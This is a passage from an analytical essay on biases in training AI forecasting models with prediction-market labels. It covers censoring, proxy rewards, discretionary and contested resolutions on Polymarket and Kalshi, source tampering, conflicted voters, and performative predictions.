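Questions written from news reports cover what journalists thought was worth reporting, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their data. Journalists are more likely to report that a minister resigned than that she stayed in her job, so a model trained on such questions may learn that the world changes more often than it does.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues wrote the questions from articles published before the forecast date, so the outcome couldn't influence what they asked. But they discarded questions that their resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. This can remove a larger share of the noes than of the yeses, because many articles will report a merger, but there may be none saying that a merger didn't happen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions should resolve yes, and the resolver can settle 95% of those and 70% of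 the others with high confidence. The final dataset has 190 yeses and 560 noes, so the yes rate rises from 20% to about 25%.

To exclude trivial questions, Ye and colleagues removed events from *Forecast-Dojo* if the market had already given the actual outcome a near-certain probability. This filter depends on the outcome. Suppose the market gives each of 100 events a 97% chance, and 97 happen. A strict version of the rule removes those 97 and keeps the three that didn't happen. A model trained on the remaining events would learn to give strong evidence too little weight.

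### Questions that settle early

A similar bias arises when developers collect answers as soon as they become available. Suppose they open 1,000 questions about whether different events will happen within twelve months, and 300 resolve yes, spread evenly over the year. The other 700 can resolve no only at the deadline, so every answer collected before then is yes.

After six months, 150 questions have settled, all as yes. A model trained on these 150 would get the best reward by answering 100% to everything, although the right average is 30%. The other 850 questions are also informative, because nothing has happened on any of them for half a year, but the training data don't include them.

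Adding new questions regularly reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the developers open 1,000 such questions every month for 18 months and then train on all that have settled, they have 8,650 answers, 3,750 (43%) of them yes. The bias is toward no for questions such as "Will the prime minister stay in office all year?", where only a no can come early.

The simplest remedy is to use whole cohorts. Developers group questions by their original deadline and train on a group only after every deadline in it has passed. Turtel and colleagues did this for their Polymarket test set by keeping only questions that were due to close before they collected the data, but they don't list this step for the training set. The disadvantage is that developers can't use any of the 1,000 questions in the example for a year.

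Developers who can't wait can borrow a method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Instead of a single probability, the model gives F(t), the probability that the event happens by time t, and f(t), how quickly that probability is rising at t. Its reward is then

- log f(t) if the event happened at time t, and
- log(1 − F(c)) if the event hadn't happened by time c, when the developers stopped looking.

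This is called a *survival likelihood*. It applies the logarithmic score to what is known so far, so honest forecasts still get the best average reward if the stopping date doesn't depend on the events.

In the example, the model does best after six months by setting F(6) to 150/1,000, or 15%, which is correct. But the data can't show what will happen in the second half of the year. If the developers assume the same number of events each month, they get 30% for the full year. If they assume the monthly chance of an event stays the same for cases where it hasn't happened yet, they get 1 − 0.85² = 27.75%.

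Mantic's model already produces the forecast this method requires, a distribution over when an event might happen. It combines several scenarios into that distribution and uses it to calculate the probability that the event happens by the deadline. However, Mantic rewarded the model only for that probability.

### The date of the event and the date of the ruling

The survival calculation assumes that if a question is still open, the event hasn't happened. If every yes ruling arrives a month after the event, only 125 of the 1,000 questions will have settled after six months. A developer who treats the other 875 as events that haven't happened will estimate a six-month probability of 12.5% instead of 15%. Treating those questions as unknown for the last month avoids this error.

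For a constitutive ruling, such as the grant of a licence, the event and the ruling happen together, although the news may come later. For other questions, developers need to record the dates of both the event and the ruling. On Polymarket, the ruling comes only after somebody proposes an outcome and others have had time to dispute it, so it is hard to tell from the delay when the event happened.

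In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first online report that met the market's rules. They used these dates to decide whether each event had happened by each deadline, and the results matched Polymarket's settlements in 98% of markets.

Using the wrong date can also reveal answers in replay. Turtel and colleagues (2025) picked each forecast date at random between a question's opening and its scheduled close. If an event happened two months into a one-year question, a random date would fall after the event about five times in six, and the model could then find the answer in the news. *Future-as-Label* instead uses the earliest dated source that supports the outcome. Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest possible settlement date for each test question because newspapers sometimes report events late.

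The event date is also a more informative label than a single yes or no. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would happen by various deadlines. Traders priced a strike by 28 February at 0.20 and a strike by 31 December at 0.75. The strike date settles all 25 contracts, seven as no and 18 as yes. Training only on the 28 February contract would not reward a model for predicting that a strike was likely that year.

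Dividing the February price by the year-end price separates when a strike would happen from whether it would. Traders thought there was a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year, and a 0.20/0.75 = 27% chance that it would come by the end of February if it came at all. If the 75% chance had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, the February price would have been only about 0.03, so traders knew something about the timing.

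Traders usually knew less about when an event would happen than about whether it would. Across 282 sets of contracts like these, Fan and colleagues found that only about one eighth of the information in prices was about timing, and that estimate is uncertain enough that the true amount could be zero. One day before the first report, prices were at 0.5 or higher for only 56% of the geopolitical events that happened. They were that high for the correct outcome in all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance.

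### Substitutes for a late ruling

When replay isn't possible, developers can reward the model using a signal that arrives sooner, most obviously a market price. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. An outcome is authoritative but noisy, since an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. Prices give steady feedback, but they can reflect thin trading, traders copying one another, or mistakes.

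If an event's real probability is 30%, a single outcome has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the average of n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. A price that is always five percentage points too high has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. Developers would need about 84 comparable outcomes to estimate the probability as accurately as this price does. With more than 84, the average is more accurate, because additional outcomes reduce its noise while the price's bias stays the same.

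A model rewarded for matching prices learns what traders believe, including their mistakes. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million sports trades on the exchange Kalshi. Midway through a contract's life, prices matched how often teams won, but they diverged sharply from actual win rates as settlement approached, so a model trained on late prices would learn the distortion. A contract also pays out according to the ruling, so even a perfect price gives the probability of a ruling rather than of the underlying outcome.

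Another substitute is an *intermediate outcome*, such as a committee's vote on a bill that parliament won't decide on for a year. The model learns to predict the committee's vote, and that prediction is converted into a chance of the bill becoming law. Suppose 80% of the bills that the committee approves become law, and 5% of those it rejects. If the model gives a bill a 60% chance in committee, its chance of becoming law is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 50%. This works only if the two rates are the same for all bills. If the committee tends to approve popular but unconstitutional bills that parliament later drops, the estimate for those bills will be too high.

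Developers can also grade the research instead of the forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) argues that outcomes are a poor measure of reasoning, because chance can make a guess right or a well-supported forecast wrong. With a rubric, or written list of criteria, developers can reward good research before the ruling. But whoever writes and applies the rubric becomes a new adjudicator, and the model may learn to produce research that looks thorough without forecasting any better.

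The last substitute is an average over similar past cases, which addresses the randomness in rewards based on single outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this problem with a fair coin. The right forecast for heads is 50%, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the reward is partly random. If the model forecasts 40% on one attempt and 60% on another, heads strengthens the 60% forecast and tails strengthens the 40% forecast. These effects cancel only over many tosses.

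In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model based on each game's result failed, partly because a single result is noisy. They then rewarded it for matching how often teams had won from similar positions in the past. If teams in a certain position had won 70% of the time, the best forecast was 70%, whether or not the team in the current game went on to win.

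The trained model's probabilities matched how often teams won about as well as the betting market's did. The researchers made a second change, stopping the reward from altering the model's written reasoning, so the averages may not fully explain this result. A simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score as the model.

This reward teaches the model to predict the historical rate for cases of the same type. If a team's quarterback has just been injured and the past averages ignore injuries, a model that correctly lowers its forecast from 70% to 55% loses reward. The method suits football, where thousands of past plays resemble the current one. For a ceasefire between two governments, developers would have to decide which past wars count as similar, and the model would learn whatever rate resulted from that choice.

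## Discretion in settling forecasting questions

Several projects that train models on past events take their labels from Polymarket, so a model's reward depends on how Polymarket decides what happened. Usually the decision is easy, as when the question is whether a team won or a price passed a threshold. But some questions depend on the meaning of words such as "suit" or "invade", and somebody has to decide whether a well-documented event fits the question.

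### From proposal to vote

Every Polymarket market has written rules that name a source for the outcome, an end date and the treatment of awkward cases. Polymarket's *Resolution* tells traders to read them, because the rules decide the settlement and the title only describes the question. Once the outcome seems clear, the procedure has up to four steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, typically $750.
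2. For the next two hours, anyone else can dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the market settles as proposed, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first dispute leads to a second round, with a new proposal that people can dispute in turn.
4. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. People submit evidence and arguments for 24 to 48 hours, and the token holders then vote over about 48 hours.

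Voters can also decide that the question came too early or, in rare cases, that neither answer applies. If neither applies, shares on both sides pay 50 cents each.

A settlement may go undisputed because nobody checked it. A successful disputer gains half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Counting only the bonds, disputing is worthwhile only for someone with more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Traders with money in the market have more reason to object, but many markets are small. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) reports that the median market's lifetime trading volume is $3,542.

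Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, settles its own markets. Its operations team checks each outcome against a source named in advance, such as a government statistic or a league's results, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*).

Metaculus, where people forecast without trading, also relies on its own staff and moderators to settle questions. Staff call a question "ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened, and annul one when events are clear but the question doesn't say how to count them. Either way, forecasters receive no score.

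Resolvers on all three sites are supposed to apply the question's written rules, but their settlement normally stands even if they misapply them. The scorer in Hart's game of cricket is in the same position.

### How often people dispute a settlement

Published dispute rates differ by a factor of about seven, partly because the studies count different things. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, count individual disputes relative to the number of proposals. Mahrous counts markets with at least one dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) do the same in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, but their total also includes markets that were still open.

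| Study | What it counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | Disputed proposals in UMA's system, no period given | Not given | About 1.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | Disputed markets among all listed by October 2025 | 558 of 140,582 | 0.40% |
| Mahrous | Disputed markets among those with a full settlement log, to May 2026 | 1,634 of 529,408 | 0.31% |
| Jia and colleagues | Disputes compared with proposals, to September 2026 | 4,334 of 2,123,464 | 0.20% |

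A market that goes through two disputes counts once for Mahrous and twice in the last row. None of these studies counts votes. A vote that settles a market normally follows two disputes, so the 4,334 disputes could have led to at most about 2,170 such votes, or one for every 1,000 proposals.

The mix of markets has also changed. Polymarket now lists huge numbers of recurring contracts on questions such as whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise in the next 15 minutes, which leave little to argue about. Three-quarters of the markets in Mahrous's sample date from 2026. The falling rates in the last three rows therefore don't show that traders argue less about wars or elections.

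The dispute rate across all markets is too low an estimate for developers, who often select large markets because their prices are more reliable. In Mahrous's data, disputed markets are 0.31% of those with a settlement log but account for 8.6% of the trading, so the average disputed market is about 28 times as large as the average market. When Ye and colleagues built *Forecast-Dojo*, they dropped events that lasted less than about a week, which excludes the 15-minute contracts. They then required steady trading, which cut the training pool from 9,051 events to 1,965. Disputes are probably much more common among the remaining events than among Polymarket's markets in general.

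Mahrous also examined which markets attract disputes by comparing each disputed market with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute compared with markets that settle from an automatic data feed. These associations may not be causal, since a hard subject may produce both difficult rules and a dispute.

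### What counts as a suit

In 2025 a Polymarket market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Traders exchanged more than $200 million on it. Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. According to Wen and colleagues, some traders called this a suit, and others said it was not one because it had no tie or was not a matching set. People proposed and disputed both answers, and holders of UMA's token voted no. Traders who had bet on yes accused the voters of being too few and too subjective. A co-founder of UMA denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

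Everyone could see in the photographs what Zelensky wore, but people disagreed about whether it counted as a "suit". More evidence wouldn't have settled that. Under Metaculus's distinction, the question would be a candidate for annulment.

Suppose a model had predicted in early June, with 90% confidence, that Zelensky would appear in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and had therefore given Yes a probability of 0.9. It would have been right about the clothes, but its Brier score would have been 0.81 because the question resolved No. Training on this result would teach the model something about how UMA's voters classify men's formal clothing, which is unlikely to help it with other questions.

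The same problem arises with more serious questions. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 because the rules required the peace to be "permanent" and the two sides had reached an interim agreement. "Permanent" could refer to what the agreement promises or to how long the peace lasts. Resolvers can read the agreement, but they can't know within a few days whether the peace will last.

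### What counts as a performance

Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on who would perform at the halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's set, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket settled its market, which had over $10 million in trades, as yes because she had been there in person. Kalshi's market was larger, at $47.3 million, and under its rules, dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument didn't count as performing.

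Under Kalshi's rule, the result depended on whether she had sung at all, which was open to doubt. Kalshi judged the situation ambiguous and used a clause that gave it sole discretion in cases the rules don't cover. It froze trading and paid out at the last price, $0.26 for each yes share and $0.74 for each no share. A trader who had bet on yes complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

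Polymarket settled its question as yes, while Kalshi settled between yes and no, based on the same few seconds of television. A forecaster who expected Cardi B to appear on stage without singing could sensibly have given a high probability on Polymarket and a low one on Kalshi, because the questions differed despite their similar titles. A developer who merged the two markets by title would have contradictory labels for one event.

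The Kalshi payout makes a particularly bad label. If a developer records 0.26 as the outcome, a forecast of 0.26 gets the best Brier score, so the model earns the most reward for agreeing with the traders at the moment Kalshi halted trading, whatever happened on stage. Mahrous found that 3,491 of 802,863 Polymarket markets (0.4%) had similarly irregular endings, including even splits and voided questions. Dropping such markets is simpler, but it removes cases that a forecaster couldn't have known to avoid in real time.

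### Clarifications after trading has begun

Polymarket can add notes to a market's rules while people are trading. It calls these notes "Additional context" and says that they can't change the question's fundamental intent, but that voters should consider them in a dispute.

In January 2026, a US raid captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and its rules required a military offensive intended to establish control over some part of the country. After the raid, Polymarket published a note saying that a mission to seize Maduro did not by itself qualify as an invasion.

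The raid was not in doubt, but the rule also depended on what the US government intended. That intent is a fact about the world, but it is hard to observe, especially as President Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. Traders who had bet on yes could argue that Polymarket had used the note to answer this question for the voters. Polymarket could reply that its note only applied the existing wording to an event nobody had foreseen when writing it. Both descriptions may be fair. A clarification is most useful when the rule leaves a doubt, and any answer then favours one side.

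Clarifications cause a separate problem in replay. If a developer downloads the market's description today and asks a model to forecast as of December 2025, the model will learn of Maduro's capture from a note added later. As with revised statistics, the remedy is to use the version of the text that existed on the forecast date. Polymarket publishes its notes on a blockchain, so developers can recover their dates.

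*Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (Haberler, July 2026) reported that two traders were suing Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin, which Polymarket had settled as "no". The traders say that Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoin in an official filing. If a court agrees with them, datasets that copied the original settlement will contain a label that the court has rejected.

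### Can language models settle disputes?

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the token holders' vote. They collected every Polymarket market whose record showed a dispute and kept the 259 that had reached a final settlement. They gave five models the official rules and told them to search the web only for information from before the vote. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

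| Model | Matched the final ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 of 259 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o with search preview | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

The top three are too close to rank on 259 questions. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the rulings were "no", so it's unclear how well a program that always gave the more common answer would have done. The prompt told models not to use later information, but they might not have followed that instruction perfectly.

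Even so, the result is some evidence that the votes aren't arbitrary. If token holders had voted at random, no model could have matched them nearly nine times in ten, so the votes must follow something that a model can work out from the rules and the news.

What the result can't show is whether the votes or the models were right. Each of these descriptions produces the same rate of agreement:

| Description | Votes that are right | Model's answers that are right | Agreement |
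|---|---|---|---|
| The voters make no mistakes | 100% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| The model makes no mistakes | 89.6% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Both make mistakes, independently | 94.5% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Both often misread rules in the same way | 75.2% | 75.2% | 89.6% |

In the last row, the voters and the model are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 19.6%, and each is right while the other is wrong on 5.2%. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to audit a subset of the questions, preferably by having several people settle them who know the subject and haven't seen the vote, though even they might disagree about the suit.

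Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would end in a dispute. They gave four models twelve worked examples and then the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. Claude caught about a third of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged a fifth of the others. If it performed the same way on all of Polymarket, where 0.31% of markets are disputed, only about one in 190 of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

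They conclude that the wording of the rules matters little and that disputes come mostly from events, such as conflicting reports. Their test doesn't establish this, because a model may not know which wordings lead to disputes. Mahrous's model, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of markets, predicted disputes better. Given one disputed market and one undisputed one, it rated the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. It also used the topic, the listing date and the type of source, so wording explains only part of this result. Because disputes are so rare, this model's warnings about individual markets would also be mostly false alarms.

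### Accuracy by subject

Kota tested AI resolvers on 1,189 Kalshi questions, both ordinary and difficult. Three language models received the same search results for each question, and each gave an answer and a confidence level. The table shows how often their confidence-weighted vote matched Kalshi's settlement in the larger subject groups and two small ones.

| Subject | Questions | Matched Kalshi |
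|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

Across all subjects, the vote matched 83.4% of settlements, compared with 59% for always answering no. The figure fell to 76.1% when the models could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, because some models changed answers that had matched after reading the reasoning of confident models. Kota also cites results from two companies that build such systems. Chainlink Labs reported 99.7% accuracy on sports but 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency, and UMA's own bot was right about 90% of the time.

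"Accuracy" in this research usually means agreement with the official settlement. Kota acknowledges that the labels are Kalshi's judgments, but sorts the mismatches into five kinds of failure, such as missing evidence and confusion about dates, none of which allows for a mistake by Kalshi. On 164 questions, both the vote and the discussion gave a different answer from Kalshi's. Most of these are probably errors by the models, which tended to be wrong on the same questions, but a questionable settlement would look the same in the data.

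Low agreement isn't a measure of discretion either, because the models may lack the facts they need to settle a question. For example, whether a coin traded above a certain price at noon on a certain day is a matter of record, but the news articles that a search returns may not mention it. The models could then fail on a question that requires no judgment from a human resolver.

All three models agreed confidently on 47% of the questions, and they matched Kalshi on 97.9% of those. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. This would save work on routine cases, but people would no longer check questions that the models all misread in the same way, because the models would agree confidently on those too.

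### Prompts that begin with the rules

Designers of forecasting agents already tell them to predict the ruling. In Ye and colleagues' prompts for *Forecast-Dojo*, the first step is to "pin down what resolves the question". The agent must read the criteria exactly, including the source and the date, and the prompt warns that "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning" (though such a forecast can score well by luck). If the rules name a source, the version for agents without search tools tells them to consider what that source is likely to show. Ye and colleagues kept the same first step in *ALPHABET*, where Polymarket's settlements determined their model's reward.

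There is a good case for the instruction, since the rules are part of the question and a forecaster who ignores them is answering a different one. Anyone who wants to trade on the forecast also needs the probability of the settlement, because the settlement determines the payout. Forecasters also often learn from the rules which details matter, such as whether Kalshi required Cardi B to sing.

The argument against rewarding skill with fine print is that it isn't knowledge of the world, and a single score mixes the two. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 30 depend on how the voters who resolve them will read a word. Two models give identical forecasts on the other 970. On the 30, one model gives 0.5 each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The other has learned how the voters read such words, puts 90% on the right answer each time, and scores 0.01. The second model's overall score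 is better by 0.0072, even though it knows no more about politics or economics. That difference is about a third of the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training with the Brier reward.

Someone who asks an AI system whether a war is likely to end needs its political knowledge and has little use for its knowledge of how the question will be settled. *Forecast-Dojo*'s market benchmark reflects both kinds of knowledge. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that someone who sees only the price can't tell how much of it reflects the event and how much reflects expectations about the token holders who vote on the outcome. An agent that beats the market may therefore have better information about the event or a better model of the voters.

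On most questions the ruling matches what happened, as Fan and colleagues found when they compared news reports with Polymarket's settlements. The prompt does little harm on these questions. But the others can include the largest markets, and they account for a growing share of a model's measured progress as the model gets better at everything else.

### Tighter rules or broader judgment

One remedy is to leave resolvers less to decide. Steptoe advises platforms to define their terms, name the deciding source, and test the rules against odd cases such as surprise appearances before trading opens. Mahrous's findings support naming the source but are mixed on clauses for odd cases. Markets with such a clause had more disputes, perhaps because people write one when they expect trouble, but among those markets, the ones with fuller coverage had fewer. Extra clauses can also make the rules harder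 to read, and markets with harder-to-read rules had more disputes.

Tight rules still leave room for judgment. Kalshi's definition of performing covered how to treat dancing, but Kalshi still had to decide how to treat mouthed lyrics. Polymarket had a contract on whether there would be activity in the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unknown creator, and its rules identified those wallets by the labels of a data company, Arkham. In December 2026 the contract went to final review after people challenged two proposals to settle it as yes, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

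The Arkham rule also shows a drawback that precision can have. Nobody has to prove who owns the wallets, which makes the question much easier to settle. But if Arkham has labelled the wrong wallets, a correct settlement is not evidence about Satoshi. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an automated system can guarantee that data came from a particular source but not that the source was right. A model trained on many such questions learns to predict what the sources will report. Similarly, a rule that counts only a signed and published ceasefire gives clean labels but misses a truce that both armies observe without signing anything.

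The other remedy is to let resolvers decide what the question was meant to ask. A sensible resolver could then count the unsigned truce, or refuse to count a photo opportunity that technically met the rules. This keeps the label closer to what people wanted to know, as long as the resolver understands the subject and is consistent. But forecasters can no longer work out the answer from the text, and a model gains more from studying the resolver. Steptoe advises platforms to limit discretionary clauses because using them in a large market invites complaints.

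The right remedy for a training set depends on what the model is for. A system that advises traders should learn from precise rules, because those rules determine whether its users make or lose money. A system meant to understand world events may get better labels from broad questions settled by several knowledgeable people, even if they sometimes disagree. Their disagreement is worth recording. Annulling more questions, as Metaculus can, keeps the worst labels out of the training data for both kinds of system but leaves them untrained on unclear cases.

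Developers who rely on Polymarket can find out which labels were contested, because Jia and colleagues' dataset links each market to its proposals, disputes and settlement. A dispute shows only that somebody objected, so the developer still has to read the rules and the evidence to judge whether the objection had merit.

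## When a prediction or a stake influences the ruling

A forecaster can score well by learning about the world, learning about the adjudicator, or changing the ruling. Someone who has bet on a Polymarket question can try to change the ruling directly by voting in the dispute over it.

In the earlier notation, the probability of a yes ruling is q = sp + f(1 − p). A trader can raise q by raising p, the probability of the event, or by raising s or f, the probabilities that the adjudicator records a yes when the event does or does not happen. For example, a trader who has bet on a rail strike could raise p by paying union leaders to call one. If the trader instead bribes the adjudicator to rule yes, the dataset will record a strike even though the trains ran as normal.

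### Tampering with a source

In November 2025 Polymarket had a $1.3 million market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The rules in Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* counted a certain intersection as captured if any part of it was red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine’s Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket’s War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance just as the market settled, and that the advance then disappeared from the map. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, Ukraine was still fighting for the town days later.

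The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed that somebody had made an unauthorised edit overnight, which was gone before the next day's work began. Responsible Statecraft cites a source who said the institute had fired a staff member. The institute didn't confirm this, and neither account establishes that the person who made the edit had placed a bet.

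Some winners stood to make up to 33,000%, which implies a yes share had cost about 0.3 cents. A model that gave the capture a probability of 0.003 would have been right about the battle but received a Brier score of 0.994, almost the worst possible. Yet the settlement arguably followed the rules, under which the outcome depended on the colour of the map.

In April 2026, somebody may have tampered with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who made a profit of $21,398 by betting $119, 20 times their usual amount, that the temperature in Paris would pass about 64°F (18°C) on 15 April. The airport's sensor recorded a sudden spike that day, but no other station in the area did. The French weather service inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police,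 according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The lack of a spike at nearby stations is good evidence that the reading was wrong, but it doesn't show who caused it.

Bettors have also pressured a journalist to change his report. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) recounts reporting for the Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Traders had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. Those who had bet on no wanted him to write that the missile had been intercepted. They emailed him repeatedly, and somebody circulated a forged reply in which he seemed to agree. A bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him, and another man sent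 death threats.

Fabian briefly considered revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he stood by it and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. If a reporter in his position changed a report under pressure, a developer would have trouble noticing, because a language model checking the settlement against the news would read the altered version.

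### Voters with bets of their own

Holders of the UMA token settle Polymarket's most contested questions. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of their votes and bets, which Chepkova (2026) summarizes in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. *Strange Judges*, by readon, gives the Journal's count of these disputes as more than 300. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half of the voting power.

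In the Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) found that voters had active bets in 36 (72%) of 50 randomly sampled markets settled by vote. The gap between 72% and one in five is too large to be sampling error, but the two analyses may have covered different periods or linked wallets to accounts differently.

In Devor's sample, every voter who had a bet voted for the side they had bet on. The bets may have influenced their votes, but honest voters would often do the same, because someone who thinks the answer is yes will both buy yes shares and vote yes. A better test would take disputes where most voters without bets chose one side, and check whether voters who had bet on the other side voted for it anyway.

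Polymarket replied that voters lose tokens for incorrect votes. In practice, the penalty falls on voters in the minority, so it encourages them to vote with the expected majority. The penalty may also be small compared with what a voter could win on a bet. Suppose a voter would lose $50 for being in the minority and holds shares that pay $10,000 if the answer is yes. Even if she is almost sure the majority will say no, she gains on average by voting yes if her vote raises the chance of a yes ruling by more than half a percentage point.

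UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. A recount without those votes could check this, but it would miss their effect on other voters. In a $12 million market on whether President Trump had talked to China's president in March, the price of Yes rose to 96.5% without any fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the vote had announced on Discord that they were voting Yes. Polymarket then published a clarification that favoured No, dozens of voters switched, and No won. When voters are penalised for being in the minority, any prominent statement about how the vote will go gives them a reason to vote that way.

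### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster without a bet or a vote can still affect the outcome if people act on the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Police patrols that follow a crime forecast have a similar effect on recorded crime. They write the distribution of outcomes as D(θ) because it depends on the model's parameters, θ, so a developer who changes the model also changes the data used to judge it.

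With a single yes-or-no question, the idea needs only one variable. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability r that a bank will suffer a run, and nervous readers withdraw their money. Let h(r) be the real probability of a run once the forecast is out:

h(r) = 0.15 + 0.25r.

A forecast of 0.15 would be correct if nobody read it, but publishing it raises the probability to 0.1875. If the newspaper then publishes 0.1875 for the next bank in the same position, the probability becomes about 0.197. The forecasts settle at the *fixed point*, the value where r = h(r), which is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. A published forecast of 0.20 is accurate partly because publishing it raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.20.

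A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that the forecaster will report the fixed point. The expected Brier score is

(r − h(r))² + h(r)(1 − h(r)).

The first term is the penalty for being inaccurate. Ordinarily, the second term doesn't depend on the report, which is why honesty is optimal. When the report can influence the ruling, the forecaster can reduce the second term by making the outcome more predictable.

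| Published forecast | Real probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1625 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.180 |

A forecast of 0.05 gets the best score, although the real probability is then more than three times as high. The forecaster gains by calming depositors, because a less likely run is easier to predict. In this example the false forecast also does some good, but the incentive can work in the opposite direction. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a coin that is more likely to land heads when the forecast is higher. With one choice of numbers, the honest forecast is about 0.77, but the best score comes from forecasting 0.90, which raises the real chance only to 0.80.

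*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, where the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast other than 0 or 1 is almost never exactly honest.

They also found that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the real probability is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the bank example this is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, which is exactly the gap between the forecast of 0.05 and the real probability of 0.1625. So when a forecast has little influence on the outcome, that influence can cause only a small error.

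For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. But it has to penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalty is small. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

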